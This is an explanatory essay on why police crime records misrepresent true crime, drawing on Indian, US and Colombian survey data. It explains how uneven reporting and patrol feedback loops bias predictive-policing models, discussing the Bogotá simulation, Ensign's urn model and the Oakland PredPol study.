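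The NCRB warns against treating its figures as a measure of crime. Its 2021 edition described a rise in crime and a rise in registration by police as "clearly two different things", as quoted in Sentinel Assam's *Making sense of crime statistics*. A fall in the figures could likewise reflect less registration rather than less crime.

Registered crime rose by 28% in 2020, the year of India's first pandemic lockdowns. Factly explains that the rise did not reflect an overall increase in crime, because police had registered large numbers of cases against people who broke lockdown orders. Even in an ordinary year, many cases depend on what police look for. About 40% of the cases registered in 2024 fell under "special and local laws", which cover matters such as drugs and illegal liquor, where officers discover many of the offences themselves.

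The 2024 edition still appears to be the latest. In September 2026, a newspaper column relied on it, and Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) gave the number of registered rapes up to 2025 but court figures only up to 2024.

### Comparing places by their records

Officials and commentators often treat the number of registered cases as the number of crimes. In November 2026, Delhi Police gave the home ministry a report showing that registered rape cases had fallen by nearly 25% since 2016. IANS's *25 pc drop in sexual crimes against women, children in Delhi* (2026) presented this as a drop in the crimes themselves. Registered cases would also fall if fewer women went to the police, or if more officers refused to register their complaints.

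Comparisons between states are even harder to interpret. In 2024 police registered 130.7 crimes against women per 100,000 women in Delhi, 64.6 in India as a whole and 5.1 in Nagaland. CEDA cautions that a low rate may mean that women cannot report crimes or that police do not register them.

One partial check is to compare these rates with rates for crimes that are hard to hide, such as murder. Factly did this with the 2019 figures. Kerala's overall crime rate was several times that of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, but its murder rate was lower. Kerala's recorded rape rate was among the three highest in the country, while Uttar Pradesh's was half the national average. Better reporting and registration in Kerala would explain this pattern more easily than a population that commits many rapes but few murders.

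The check does not always point to under-registration. Singh (2026), in *The NCRB numbers challenge Akhilesh's crime narrative*, argues that Uttar Pradesh has become safer. He cites a 2024 rate of 180.2 penal-code cases per 100,000 people, against 252.3 nationally. That comparison is weak by itself, but he also gives the murder rate, which was 1.3 in Uttar Pradesh and 1.9 nationally. Both of the state's rates are about 30% below the national average, so missing records may explain less of its low overall rate in 2024 than in 2019. The murder rate is still only a rough guide to rates of theft or sexual violence, which have different causes.

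Registration can also vary by type of crime within a single force. Delhi has a high recorded rate of crimes against women, which may partly reflect police readiness to register such cases. But it recorded only 404 cybercrimes in 2024, or 0.4% of the national total, although about 1.5% of Indians live there and many of them bank and shop online. Officers may be filing online fraud under another heading or not registering it.

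### What victims told survey interviewers

India has no nationwide crime survey like those in the United States and England, although two official committees had recommended one by 2013. The best evidence comes from two surveys of large cities, both about ten years old.

The Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative (CHRI), a non-profit, worked with the Indian Statistical Institute and the research company Nielsen to survey households in Delhi and Mumbai about crimes between July 2014 and June 2015. The reporting rates were 46.8% in Delhi and 41.8% in Mumbai, according to TwoCircles' *Only 50 percent crimes reported in Delhi, Mumbai*. According to Scroll.in, about half of the reported crimes became FIRs, and the official figures included around a quarter of all crimes. People almost always told the police about deaths and missing persons, so the share of other crimes in the official figures would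 be lower.

The survey found that only 7.5% of sexual harassment incidents in Delhi and 11.1% in Mumbai were reported to the police. DNA (2016) reports that 75 of the 2,700 women interviewed in Delhi described harassment, as did 39 of 2,006 in Mumbai. If each woman described one incident, only about six incidents in Delhi and four in Mumbai were reported. The survey supports the conclusion that women rarely report harassment, but it includes too few cases to show that the reporting rate differs between the two cities.

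A spokesman for the Mumbai police rejected the findings and pointed out that official figures showed reported cases were increasing. But reported cases can increase even when the reporting rate is low, and the increase does not show how many victims never went to the police.

The IDFC Institute, a Mumbai research organisation, ran a larger survey of 20,597 households in Mumbai, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, finishing its fieldwork in February 2017. Deccan Herald gives the Delhi sample as 6,187. Interviewers asked about seven kinds of crime, including theft, assault and house break-ins, and about people's dealings with the police.

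In Delhi, 8% of people had been victims of theft. According to IndiaSpend, 45% of them went to the police, and only 16% of those who went got an FIR. So out of every 100 theft victims, 55 never went to the police, 38 went but didn't get an FIR, and 7 got one. According to Firstpost, 6% to 8% of theft victims got an FIR across Delhi and the other three cities.

If Delhi's stations had registered reported thefts as fully as English forces now record crime, the same reports would have produced about six times as many theft records. A low recording rate also makes comparisons between places less reliable. A station that registers 24% of reported thefts will have 50% more records than one that registers 16% of the same number. The same eight-point gap, between 95% and 87%, would make a difference of only 9%.

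The institute published its data by police zone, a much finer breakdown than the US or English surveys allow. But if the 8% applies to households, its Delhi sample contained about 500 theft victims and fewer than 40 FIRs. These are too few to estimate a recording rate for each zone. The wider use of online FIRs may also have changed the rates since 2017.

### Violence that the law does not count

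The National Family Health Survey (NFHS) is a much larger source on violence against women. Its interviewers ask some of the women about violence as well as health. In the 2015–16 round, 5.2% of 61,906 married women had experienced sexual violence in the previous year. According to Factly, the newspaper Mint used the survey to estimate that more than 99% of sexual violence went unreported.

Much of this gap exists because Indian law does not treat rape within marriage as a crime. In the next round, NFHS-5, more than 95% of the ever-married women who had experienced sexual violence said that a current or former husband was responsible. Even if all these women had gone to the police and every officer had followed the rules, most of the assaults would not have appeared in the rape figures. CEDA notes that the published fact sheets from the newer round, NFHS-6 (2023–24), do not give comparable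 information on who committed the violence.

SBI made a similar comparison for domestic violence. In NFHS-5, 24% of ever-married women had suffered physical or sexual violence from their husbands in the previous year. At that rate, about 67 million of India's 279 million ever-married women in the relevant age group would have suffered such violence. In 2024 police registered 120,227 cases of cruelty by a husband or his relatives, roughly one for every 560 of those 67 million women. The offence of cruelty also includes mental cruelty and harassment by in-laws, so the two figures do not cover the same acts, but that difference could hardly account for such a wide gap.

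Some records also overstate sexual violence. According to CEDA's summary, the journalist Rukmini S. read every rape judgment from Delhi's seven district courts in 2013 and found that the largest group of cases involved consenting couples, often from different castes or religions, whose parents opposed the relationship. In most of these cases, parents had reported an elopement as abduction and rape. The law also treats sex with anyone under 18 as rape, even if the younger person describes it as consensual. A map of rape FIRs would therefore include neighbourhoods where families try to control their daughters' relationships, as well as places where women are in danger.

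### Records that rise when practice changes

Recorded rapes rose sharply after the 2012 Delhi case. Business Standard calculates that Indian police registered roughly 928,000 rapes between 1971 and 2025, and that 47.2% of them date from 2013 or later, which makes up only 24% of the period. It links the rise largely to the 2013 law, which broadened the definition of rape. But the population also grew, attitudes changed and police faced public pressure, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each cause contributed, or whether more rapes took place.

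Three studies separate these causes more convincingly. *The Power of Political Voice* (2012), by Lakshmi Iyer, Anandi Mani, Prachi Mishra and Petia Topalova, examines a 1993 constitutional reform that reserved a third of local council seats for women. States put the reform into effect in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in recorded crime between states that had already done so and those that had not. Recorded crimes against women rose by 46% after the reform.

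To find out whether this meant more violence or more reporting, they looked at crimes that women's representation should not affect in the same way. Crimes against men and crimes unrelated to the victim's sex did not increase, which makes a general rise in crime or improvement in record-keeping unlikely. A backlash by men against women in office could still have raised crimes against women alone. The researchers considered this but concluded that greater reporting was the main cause. Their evidence is indirect because they relied mostly on police records.

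In *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India*, a team led by Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo directly measured the police's part in whether crimes are registered. They worked with the state police in 162 stations serving almost 8 million people, and randomly chose which stations received reforms such as staff training. They also sent decoys to stations to try to register invented crimes. The researchers wrote the stories, so they knew what each decoy had reported. An officer's refusal therefore could not reflect less crime or less willingness to report it, which means the decoy visits isolate q in the formula.

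Officers became more willing to register cases once they knew that a complainant might be a decoy, so the visits changed the behaviour they were meant to measure. This suggests that officers often refuse cases by choice and that supervision can change this, though it does not show how long the improvement lasts after the visits stop. Recorded crime could rise when a station improved, so the team also judged the reforms by interviewing the public about their experience of crime and the police.

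*Policing in patriarchy* (2022), by Sandip Sukhtankar, Gabrielle Kruks-Wisner and Akshay Mangla, reports a trial of a police reform aimed at women in Madhya Pradesh. The researchers randomly assigned 180 police stations, serving 23.4 million people, to three groups. One group carried on as before, another set up women's help desks with trained staff and a private place to talk, and the third set up the same desks but had female officers run them.

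Stations with help desks registered more cases of violence against women, and the effect on FIRs was strongest where women ran the desks. The desks were assigned at random, so the areas should have had similar levels of violence at the start. Any deterrent effect would have reduced the number of cases, so the increase suggests a change in reporting and registration. The researchers concluded that officers had become more likely to register the cases that women brought. A prediction model trained on those FIRs would have ranked the areas with women-run desks higher than before.

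## What a model learns when reporting differs between places

The help desks in Madhya Pradesh raised registration in some areas and not in others, so they could change how the areas ranked. Whether a gap in registration reverses the order of two places depends on how large it is compared with the difference in crime between them.

### When missing records reverse the order

Let s be the share of a place's crimes that end up in police records, which is the reporting rate multiplied by the recording rate. If we leave aside incidents that officers discover themselves, a place with C crimes has s × C records on average.

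Suppose place 1 has 100 burglaries a year and place 2 has 70. If 30% of burglaries are recorded in both places, place 1 has 30 records and place 2 has 21, so place 1 still ranks first. If 30% are recorded in place 1 but 60% in place 2, place 2 has 42 records and ranks first, even though place 1 has 43% more burglaries.

In general, when place 1 has more crime, the records put place 2 first if

s₂ × C₂ > s₁ × C₁

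Dividing both sides by s₁ × C₂ gives the condition for a reversal:

s₂ / s₁ > C₁ / C₂

The left side is how many times larger the recorded share is in place 2, and the right side is how many times more crime there is in place 1. In the example they are 2 and 1.43, so the order reverses. It would reverse whenever the recorded share in place 2 was above 43%. Incidents that officers discover add to the records in either place, and officers would have to find 13 more burglaries in place 1 than in place 2 for place 1 to have more recorded burglaries.

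The condition describes averages, but chance also affects the counts in a small cell. Suppose one cell has 10 burglaries a year and another has 7, and each burglary is recorded or missed independently of the others. The table shows how likely the quieter cell is to have more records than the busier one.

| Share recorded | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in both cells | 23% | 6% |
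| 30% in the busier cell, 60% in the quieter one | 65% | 97% |

When all places report crime at the same rate, a model ranks them in the wrong order only by chance, and more years of data make that less likely. More data has the opposite effect when reporting is so uneven that the places with more crime tend to have fewer recorded crimes.

This assumes that the gap in reporting lasts, and some of its causes probably do. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research in which residents were more willing to report crime if they saw the police as just and legitimate, which mattered more than whether they thought the police were effective. Such opinions tend to change slowly. According to the same paper, however, many influences on reporting vary over time as well as between places, and are hard to measure.

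### Offences that drop out of the objective

The same arithmetic applies to types of crime. Developers usually train a model to predict recorded crimes as accurately as possible, and each record counts once. An offence that victims report 75% of the time therefore has three times as much influence on the model per crime committed as one they report 25% of the time.

Tapp and Coen estimate that there were 1.61 million break-ins and 841,000 car thefts in the United States in 2024. At that year's reporting rates of 41% and 75%, people would have reported roughly 655,000 break-ins and 631,000 car thefts to police. A model trained on those reports would give the two offences almost equal weight, even though break-ins were nearly twice as common.

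Sexual violence may be even more underrepresented in the training data, although the evidence is less stable. Using the new US questionnaire, Truman and Tapp estimate that there were about 911,000 rapes and sexual assaults and 626,000 robberies in 2024. If victims reported 24% of the rapes and sexual assaults and 73% of the robberies, as the old questionnaire suggested for that year, police would have received about 215,000 and 460,000 reports respectively. The more common crime would then have fewer than half as many reports. But at the 2023 reporting rates of 46% and 42%, it would still have more reports than robbery.

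The survey of Delhi households gives a more extreme case, in which victims reported 7.5% of sexual harassment, or about one incident in 13. A model trained on all recorded crime could fail to predict any harassment and lose almost no measured accuracy. Developers can avoid this by training a separate model for each offence, but then someone has to decide how many patrols to assign to each.

Even when people on two streets are equally likely to report each type of crime, the street with more crime can have fewer reports. At the US reporting rates for car thefts and break-ins, a street with 10 car thefts would produce 7.5 reports on average, and a street with 15 break-ins about 6.1.

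### Why tests on held-out records miss the error

Developers normally test a model on records kept out of its training, usually the most recent ones. *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks* (2025), for example, uses two years of recorded incidents from New York and two from Chicago, divided by date into training and test periods in a ratio of seven to one. This is a sensible way to check whether a model has merely memorised the past, but it cannot reveal uneven reporting, because the same differences in reporting affect both the earlier and the later records.

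In the example of the two places, suppose police can patrol only one of them:

| Place chosen | Share of recorded crime covered | Share of all crime covered |
|---|---|---|
| Place 1 (100 burglaries, 30 records) | 42% | 59% |
| Place 2 (70 burglaries, 42 records) | 58% | 41% |

A test on held-out records would give a higher score to a model that chose place 2 than to one that had the true location of every burglary and therefore chose place 1. Collecting more records would not help, because they depend only on the number of crimes, C, multiplied by the share recorded, s. Thirty records could come from 100 crimes with 30% recorded or from 50 crimes with 60% recorded.

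An experiment with medical data shows how large a hidden error of this kind can be. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) relabelled some of the women's positive diagnoses in a chest X-ray dataset as negative before training a model, which is much like deleting crimes from one district's records. They left the test labels unchanged. A model trained on the original labels detected disease in women almost as often as in men, with a gap of 1 percentage point. The gap grew to 9 points when they relabelled 20% of the women's positive diagnoses, and to 40 points when they relabelled 80%. They could measure this only because they still had the original labels, and they point out that practitioners may not have such data.

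The damage was much smaller in some of the other datasets. In one on criminal reoffending, the gap between Black and white defendants did not change significantly, even when every positive case among Black defendants was relabelled. The effect was largest where the other inputs made it easy to infer a person's group, so that the model could learn to treat that group differently. Place-based prediction is especially vulnerable to this effect, because the model is always given the cell where each crime happened.

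Tests of fairness have the same weakness as tests of accuracy. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that trains a model to predict job applicants' future performance reviews, then uses held-out reviews to check that it treats groups equally. If managers mark some groups down unfairly, the model can pass the check while repeating their bias. An audit that compares predicted with recorded crime in rich and poor districts would have the same problem.

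One solution is to test the model against outcomes that do not depend on the police. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats studies of whether defendants fail to appear in court as more reliable than studies of rearrest, partly because police resources affect rearrest. The nearest equivalents for a crime map are murders, which police nearly always record, and gunshots detected by acoustic sensors, but neither reveals much about where burglaries happen.

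Another approach is to search the records for signs of uneven reporting. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, did this with 1.86 million crime records from Mexico City. They divided the city into 1,058 hexagons and used a neural network to match each one with 32 others that had similar patterns. Then they looked for hexagons whose mix of offences, days and hours still differed from that of their matches. The five most unusual hexagons all had fewer records than expected from their matches. One, in the outlying borough of Milpa Alta, had 33 records instead of the expected 60 or so.

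This could be a sign of under-reporting, or the area could be quiet. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues say that only outside evidence, such as a victimization survey, can show which. They add that the method will miss under-reporting if similar areas all under-report in the same way, because their records will still match. Chance is also a problem because the five hexagons had only 32 to 45 records each over about nine years, close to the team's minimum of 30.

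### An artificial Bogotá

Researchers can measure how far a model's choices are from the truth by simulating a city, because they know about every simulated crime. But the simulation has to let reporting vary between neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues applied one fixed reporting probability throughout their simulated Baltimore, so neighbourhoods with more crime could not systematically have fewer reports. They acknowledge that separate probabilities would affect their results. Ensign and colleagues assumed that reported incidents match the true crime rate, which they describe as generous to the system.

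Akpinar and colleagues dropped that assumption. They based their simulation on Bogotá because its chamber of commerce had published a crime survey with results for each of the 19 urban districts. The survey asked roughly 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of people had been victims, and 13% to 33% of those victims had reported the crime.

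The districts differ enough to meet the condition for a reversal. The last two columns below show each district's population multiplied by its survey rates, with one crime counted per victim.

| District | Victims | Reporting rate | Crimes in six months | Reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 90,400 | 11,700 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 44,900 | 6,700 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 36,200 | 11,600 |
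| Bosa | 13% | 26% | 87,500 | 22,800 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 141,500 | 39,600 |

Usaquén has slightly more crime than Bosa but about half as many reports. Usaquén has two and a half times as much crime as Puente Aranda but almost the same number of reports.

Akpinar and colleagues then built their data and tested the models in five steps:

1. They generated six years of crimes from a self-exciting model, with background crime spread around 14 centres across the city.
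2. They deleted crimes at random in each district until the totals matched its population and victimization rate. (To save computing time, they scaled the population down to one-fortieth.) What remained was the true crime.
3. They deleted crimes again, keeping only the share that the district's victims reported.
4. They discarded the first 500 days, while the simulation settled down, and trained one model on the true crimes of the next 1,500 days and another on the reported ones.
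5. On each of the following 189 days, each model chose the 50 cells with the highest predicted crime. The cells measured 1 km by 1 km, and 50 of them covered 5.7% of the city.

They repeated the process 50 times with new crimes and compared the models' choices with the true hot spots, meaning the 50 cells that really had the highest expected crime that day.

The model trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in every district. It had the same form as the process that generated the crimes, so a poor choice of model could not explain the errors that appeared when it was trained on reported crimes instead. With reported crimes, it predicted on average only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén but 126.1% in Kennedy, where that meant 3.3 extra cells a day.

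Some districts also received hot spots on days when they should have had none. In Antonio Nariño, where the reporting rate was 33%, this happened more than three times as often with reported data as with complete data. In Puente Aranda, it happened almost twice as often.

Akpinar and colleagues also recorded the lowest true crime rate among the cells the model chose in each district, to show how much crime a cell needed to be chosen. With complete data, this threshold was about 0.5 crimes a day in all the districts that regularly had hot spots. With reported data, it was 0.27 in Kennedy, 0.32 in Puente Aranda, 0.62 in Usaquén and 0.73 in Rafael Uribe Uribe. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe therefore needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be chosen.

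The reporting rates alone would suggest a factor of about 1.9 (28% divided by 15%). The measure probably accounts for some of the rest. Kennedy had many chosen cells, so the lowest was likely to be close to the cut-off, while in a district with only a few chosen cells the lowest could be well above it.

A moving average produced errors similar to the self-exciting model's, which suggests that the errors come from the data rather than from one particular formula. Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate reduced the errors but did not remove them.

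The errors did not follow wealth. Usaquén, which lost most of its hot spots, is one of the richest districts in Bogotá. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that its reporting rate is low partly because a larger share of its crimes are burglaries and thefts, which victims may consider less serious. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also reports less than average. The districts that received too many hot spots included middle-class Antonio Nariño and working-class Kennedy. In a city where reporting follows income more closely, the same mechanism could take patrols away from poor areas or concentrate them there.

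### How far the Bogotá result can be trusted

The simulation combines reporting rates from a real survey with synthetic crimes, so it shows that differences of this size can displace hot spots, not that they did so in Bogotá. Its patrols do not deter crime, discover incidents or make residents more willing to call. It also applies each district's rates to crimes that happened there, although the survey recorded where victims lived.

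The simulation also treats the survey's reporting rates as more precise than they are. If the 10,000 respondents were spread evenly across the 19 districts, each district had about 530, of whom around 70 would have been victims. That gives each reporting rate a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. Some of the range from 13% to 33% could be sampling noise, in which case the true rates are closer together and the displacement would be smaller.

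A single rate for a whole district hides any differences within it. Buil-Gil, Moretti and Langton (2021), in *The accuracy of crime statistics*, simulated the population of Manchester from census data. They then used the Crime Survey for England and Wales to estimate which residents would suffer crimes and which of those crimes the police would learn about. On average, police did not know about 62% of the simulated crimes. This share ranged only from 61.3% to 63.5% across the city's 32 wards, but from 48.7% to 74.1% across 1,530 census output areas, the smallest units for which Britain publishes census data.

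The share of crime known to police was at most 1.06 times as high in one ward as in another, so police records could reverse the order of two wards only if their crime totals were within 6% of each other. Among the smaller output areas, the highest share was almost twice the lowest. Buil-Gil and colleagues conclude that maps of very small areas carry a greater risk of bias, which is a problem for predictive policing because it relies on small cells.

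But much of that variation is probably chance. With about 300 simulated crimes per output area, chance alone would give the unknown share a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, and the study found 3.3. Random variation would average out over several years of records, so the Manchester result is weaker evidence of lasting bias than the range suggests. Real differences between small areas could still be larger, because the simulation predicted reporting from characteristics such as age, sex, education and local deprivation, but not from trust in the police.

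### When officers record the wrong crime

A simulation by Brantingham seems at first to contradict the Bogotá result. He tested how a self-exciting model is affected when bias leads officers to misclassify crimes. An officer who takes a burglary victim less seriously might downgrade the crime to vandalism, which removes it from the burglary data. An officer who is biased against a suspect might upgrade a trespass to a burglary, which adds one. Since police learn of most property crimes from victims, Brantingham expects downgrading to be much more common. Downgrading would lead a model to send too few patrols to the victims' neighbourhoods.

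He simulated crimes at a single location, using a background rate of 0.5 crimes a day and 0.6 follow-on crimes per crime, and chose a run with 620 crimes. To represent downgrading, he deleted between 2% and 20% of them at random and re-estimated the model, five times at each level. To represent upgrading, he added crimes in the same proportions. For comparison, he measured how much the estimates varied between five runs without misclassification.

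Downgrading lowered the estimated background rate in proportion to the number of crimes deleted. But with one small exception, the average estimates stayed within the normal variation between runs until Brantingham had deleted about 20% of the crimes. Upgrading had a noticeable effect sooner, and he sees greater cause for concern once it exceeds 5%. The extra crimes raised the background rate and, to his surprise, made crimes look less clustered, because he had scattered them evenly over time.

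The two simulations are compatible, partly because the amounts of missing data are very different. Brantingham deleted at most 20% of crimes, while under-reporting in Bogotá removed between 67% and 87%. The ranking depends on the difference between districts, which is also large. Usaquén had 13 reports for every 100 crimes, but would have had 28 at Kennedy's reporting rate. This is equivalent to downgrading 54% of Usaquén's reports and none of Kennedy's.

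They also measure different things. Brantingham used only one location, so he could test whether the model's estimates changed, but not whether one cell fell below another in the ranking. Suppose officers downgrade 15% of burglaries in one cell and none elsewhere. The effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in his test, yet on average the cell would now rank below any cell with up to 15% less crime.

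Brantingham's simulation suggests that a low rate of misclassification, such as the 4% that auditors found in England and Wales in 2014, does little harm to a model's estimates if the errors are random. He acknowledges that random misclassification is not very realistic, and that the results might be quite different if officers tended to misclassify crimes that came in clusters. He left victims' under-reporting out of the experiments.

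## How patrols shape the data that directs the next patrols

Real patrols add the incidents they discover to the crime records, which creates a feedback loop between predictions, patrols and records. The simulated patrols in Bogotá had no effect on the records.

### An urn with two colours

Ensign and colleagues studied this loop with an urn model, a device from probability theory in which draws from a container of coloured balls change what the container holds. Suppose a police force has one officer and two districts, red and blue. The balls in the urn are the crime records. Each day follows the same steps:

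1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
2. The officer discovers an incident there with a probability equal to the district's crime rate.
3. If so, the officer adds one more ball of that colour.

For the moment, residents report nothing, so every record comes from a patrol.

Let both districts have the same amount of crime, but let the urn start with 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, perhaps because the police used to patrol the red district more. When the officer next discovers an incident, there is a 60% chance that it is in the red district, which makes the red share 61/101, and a 40% chance that it is in the blue one, which makes it 60/101. The average of the two is

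0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.6

Because the red district starts with 60% of the records, it gets 60% of the patrols on average, and those patrols produce 60% of the new records. Its share of the records therefore stays at 60% on average, however many patrols are sent.

Individual runs vary around that average. The long-run share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40 balls, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points. With only 6 and 4, it is 15 points, and the blue district ends up with most of the patrols in about a quarter of runs. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so two identical districts could end up at 90:10 as easily as at 50:50. If an officer instead chose the district each day by tossing a fair coin, the records would converge on equal rates.

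Now suppose the officer discovers an incident on 50% of visits to the red district and 40% of visits to the blue one. The red district has 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, of the crime. If the urn again starts at 60:40, the chance that the next record is red is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.30/0.46 = 65%

The district with more crime makes up a larger share of new records than of old ones, so its share of all records rises, which raises its share of the next records further. When it has 90% of all records, it produces about 92% of new ones, and its share stops rising only at 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference, and give the example of crime rates of 10% and 11%.

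The proof shows where the urn ends up but not how fast it gets there, and the change can be very slow. A rough calculation that ignores chance puts the red share at about 69% after 1,000 patrols and 77% after 10,000. Reaching 90% takes about a million patrols, or nearly 3,000 years at one a day, because each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills up.

Real systems leave out old records, which makes the red share grow faster. The Los Angeles program used only the last 365 days of records. Ensign and colleagues model this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The urn then holds fewer than 50 balls in the long run, and by the same rough calculation, the red share passes 90% in about two and a half years.

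Whether this outcome is a mistake depends on what the patrols are for. Ensign and colleagues assume that a district with 56% of the crime should get 56% of the police. A commander who wanted a single patrol to cover as much crime as possible would send it to the red district every day. Hot spot maps work in much the same way, since cells below the cut-off get no box. By the commander's standard, the urn with unequal rates gives the right answer. The urn with equal rates is more troubling, because it can favour one district indefinitely only because of its past records.

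### What reported incidents change

Residents' calls enter the records whether or not an officer is nearby. In the fuller version of the model, both districts add reported incidents every day, and the patrolled district also adds discovered ones. Let w be the weight of discovered incidents and 1 − w the weight of reported ones. If residents report crime in proportion to the true rates, the red share x settles where it equals the red share of new records:

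x = [w × 0.5x + (1 − w) × 0.5] / [w × (0.5x + 0.4(1 − x)) + (1 − w) × 0.9]

The top line is the weight of new red records per day, and the bottom line is the weight of all new records. Solving for x gives:

| Weight of discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols in the red district |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55.6% |
| 5% | 55.7% |
| 50% | 58.3% |
| 90% | 74.5% |
| 99% | 96.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

Reported incidents reduce the runaway effect without removing it, as Ensign and colleagues stress. The table suggests that the remaining error is tiny when officers discover few of the incidents themselves, as with burglary, but serious when they discover nearly all of them, as with drug possession.

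Reports from residents also gradually correct an inaccurate starting ratio in the urn. If the two districts have equal crime and equal reporting, the urn ends up at 50:50 even if it began at 60:40. This depends on reporting rates being equal, which they often are not, and on patrols not affecting what residents report. A resident who would never phone the police about a stolen bicycle might mention it to an officer standing outside.

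The draw from the urn is gentler than the rule that police departments use, because it gives the blue district some patrols as long as it has any balls. A system that patrols only the top-ranked places can lock in a false lead. Let s be the share of crimes that reach the records through residents, and d the further share that officers discover when they patrol. If place 1 has the patrol, it keeps it as long as

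(s + d) × C₁ > s × C₂

This is the earlier condition for a reversal, except that the patrol itself now causes the difference in recording. Suppose that s is 40% and d is 4%. Place 1 then stays on top with up to 9% less crime than place 2. For an offence that residents hardly ever report, with s at 1% and d still 4%, place 1 could keep the patrol with little more than a fifth of the crime in place 2. (These percentages are invented.)

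Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with figures from Oakland, California. They took the two areas with the most recorded drug crime, 609 and 379 incidents, and used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day as the true rates. Patrols in proportion to those rates would go to the first area 56.7% of the time. When only discovered incidents were counted, the first area's share of patrols drifted towards 100% within 1,000 days. When reported incidents were added at equal weight, the error was smaller, and the formula above gives a long-run share of about 60%.

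"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" then replaces the urn model with PredPol's published model, trained on the previous 180 days of records, and simulates a year 300 times. The share of patrols going to the first area varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level. Adding reported incidents did not fix this. As a correction, the paper proposes discarding some patrol-discovered incidents before retraining the model.

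### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland figures came from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To predict and serve?* (2016), which did more than any other study to make feedback loops a public issue. Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with a measure of crime that did not come from the police. They chose drug crime because people report their own drug use in a national health survey.

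The survey is too small to map a city, so the researchers combined it with a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matches Oakland's census figures. They used the survey to estimate each simulated resident's probability of using drugs, then added these up to estimate the number of drug users in every grid square. The estimates were fairly even across the city and varied mainly with population density. In the 2010 police records, by contrast, two largely non-white and poor areas, West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

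Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each grid square. The algorithm mostly flagged squares that were already over-represented in the records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. It would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately.

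The disparity came entirely from past policing, because the simulated patrols had not yet added any records that could feed back into the model. In a second experiment, Lum and Isaac increased the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent a patrol, and fed the extra crimes back into the model. The predicted rate in the targeted squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere, compared with a run without the extra crimes.

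The 20% increase is an assumption, not a measurement from Oakland. It also limits the feedback loop, because patrols can raise a square's records by at most a fifth, however long they continue. The urn model with only discovered incidents has no such limit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that extra discoveries reinforce existing hot spots, but weaker evidence that those hot spots would eventually receive all the patrols.

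The estimate of drug use places drug crime where users live, but people also buy and use drugs in parks, in bars and on street corners. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use takes place indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. For the remaining third or so, a map of residents may be a poor guide, but such errors would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

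### The developers' reply

PredPol's defenders pointed out that it excluded drug offences and arrests. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who has criticised predictive policing, wrote in The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* that the Oakland study was hypothetical and that PredPol avoided such data because the results would be discriminatory. Oakland did not use PredPol. Isaac and Lum replied in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that the city had budgeted $158,400 for it over two years, but the police cancelled the contract. An internal committee had found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime and worried about its effect on minority neighbourhoods.

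PredPol's co-founders made a more careful version of the argument in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). They point out that most place-based systems use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. They accept that a loop may still be possible, but say it would pull patrols towards places where people are calling for help. They write that pessimism might be warranted if a system instead used arrests or "discretionary crimes", where officers choose whether to act.

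Much of the developers' reply holds for burglary and car theft. The finding that Black residents would be targeted at twice the rate of white residents depends on drug records, so it can't simply be applied to a map of stolen cars. The urn model also supports their reply, because when discovered incidents have a weight of only 5%, the loop changes the share of patrols by about a tenth of a percentage point.

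Lum answers that the Oakland records included both arrests and drug incidents that had led to no arrest or citation, so they resembled the crime reports that PredPol uses. This corrects a detail in the criticism but does not address its main point, that officers discover most drug crime themselves, however it is recorded.

Her broader and stronger argument is that crime reports would remove the problem only if they represented all crime evenly, and the surveys show that they do not.

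Some US police agencies used PredPol's software to predict drug crimes. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports on millions of predictions that the company had left on an unsecured server. Among 38 agencies, reporters found four that had predicted drug crimes with the software between 2018 and 2021: Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois, Piscataway in New Jersey and Clovis in California. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the company told agencies not to include drug crimes but left the choice to them. Piscataway's police chief could not recall any such instruction.

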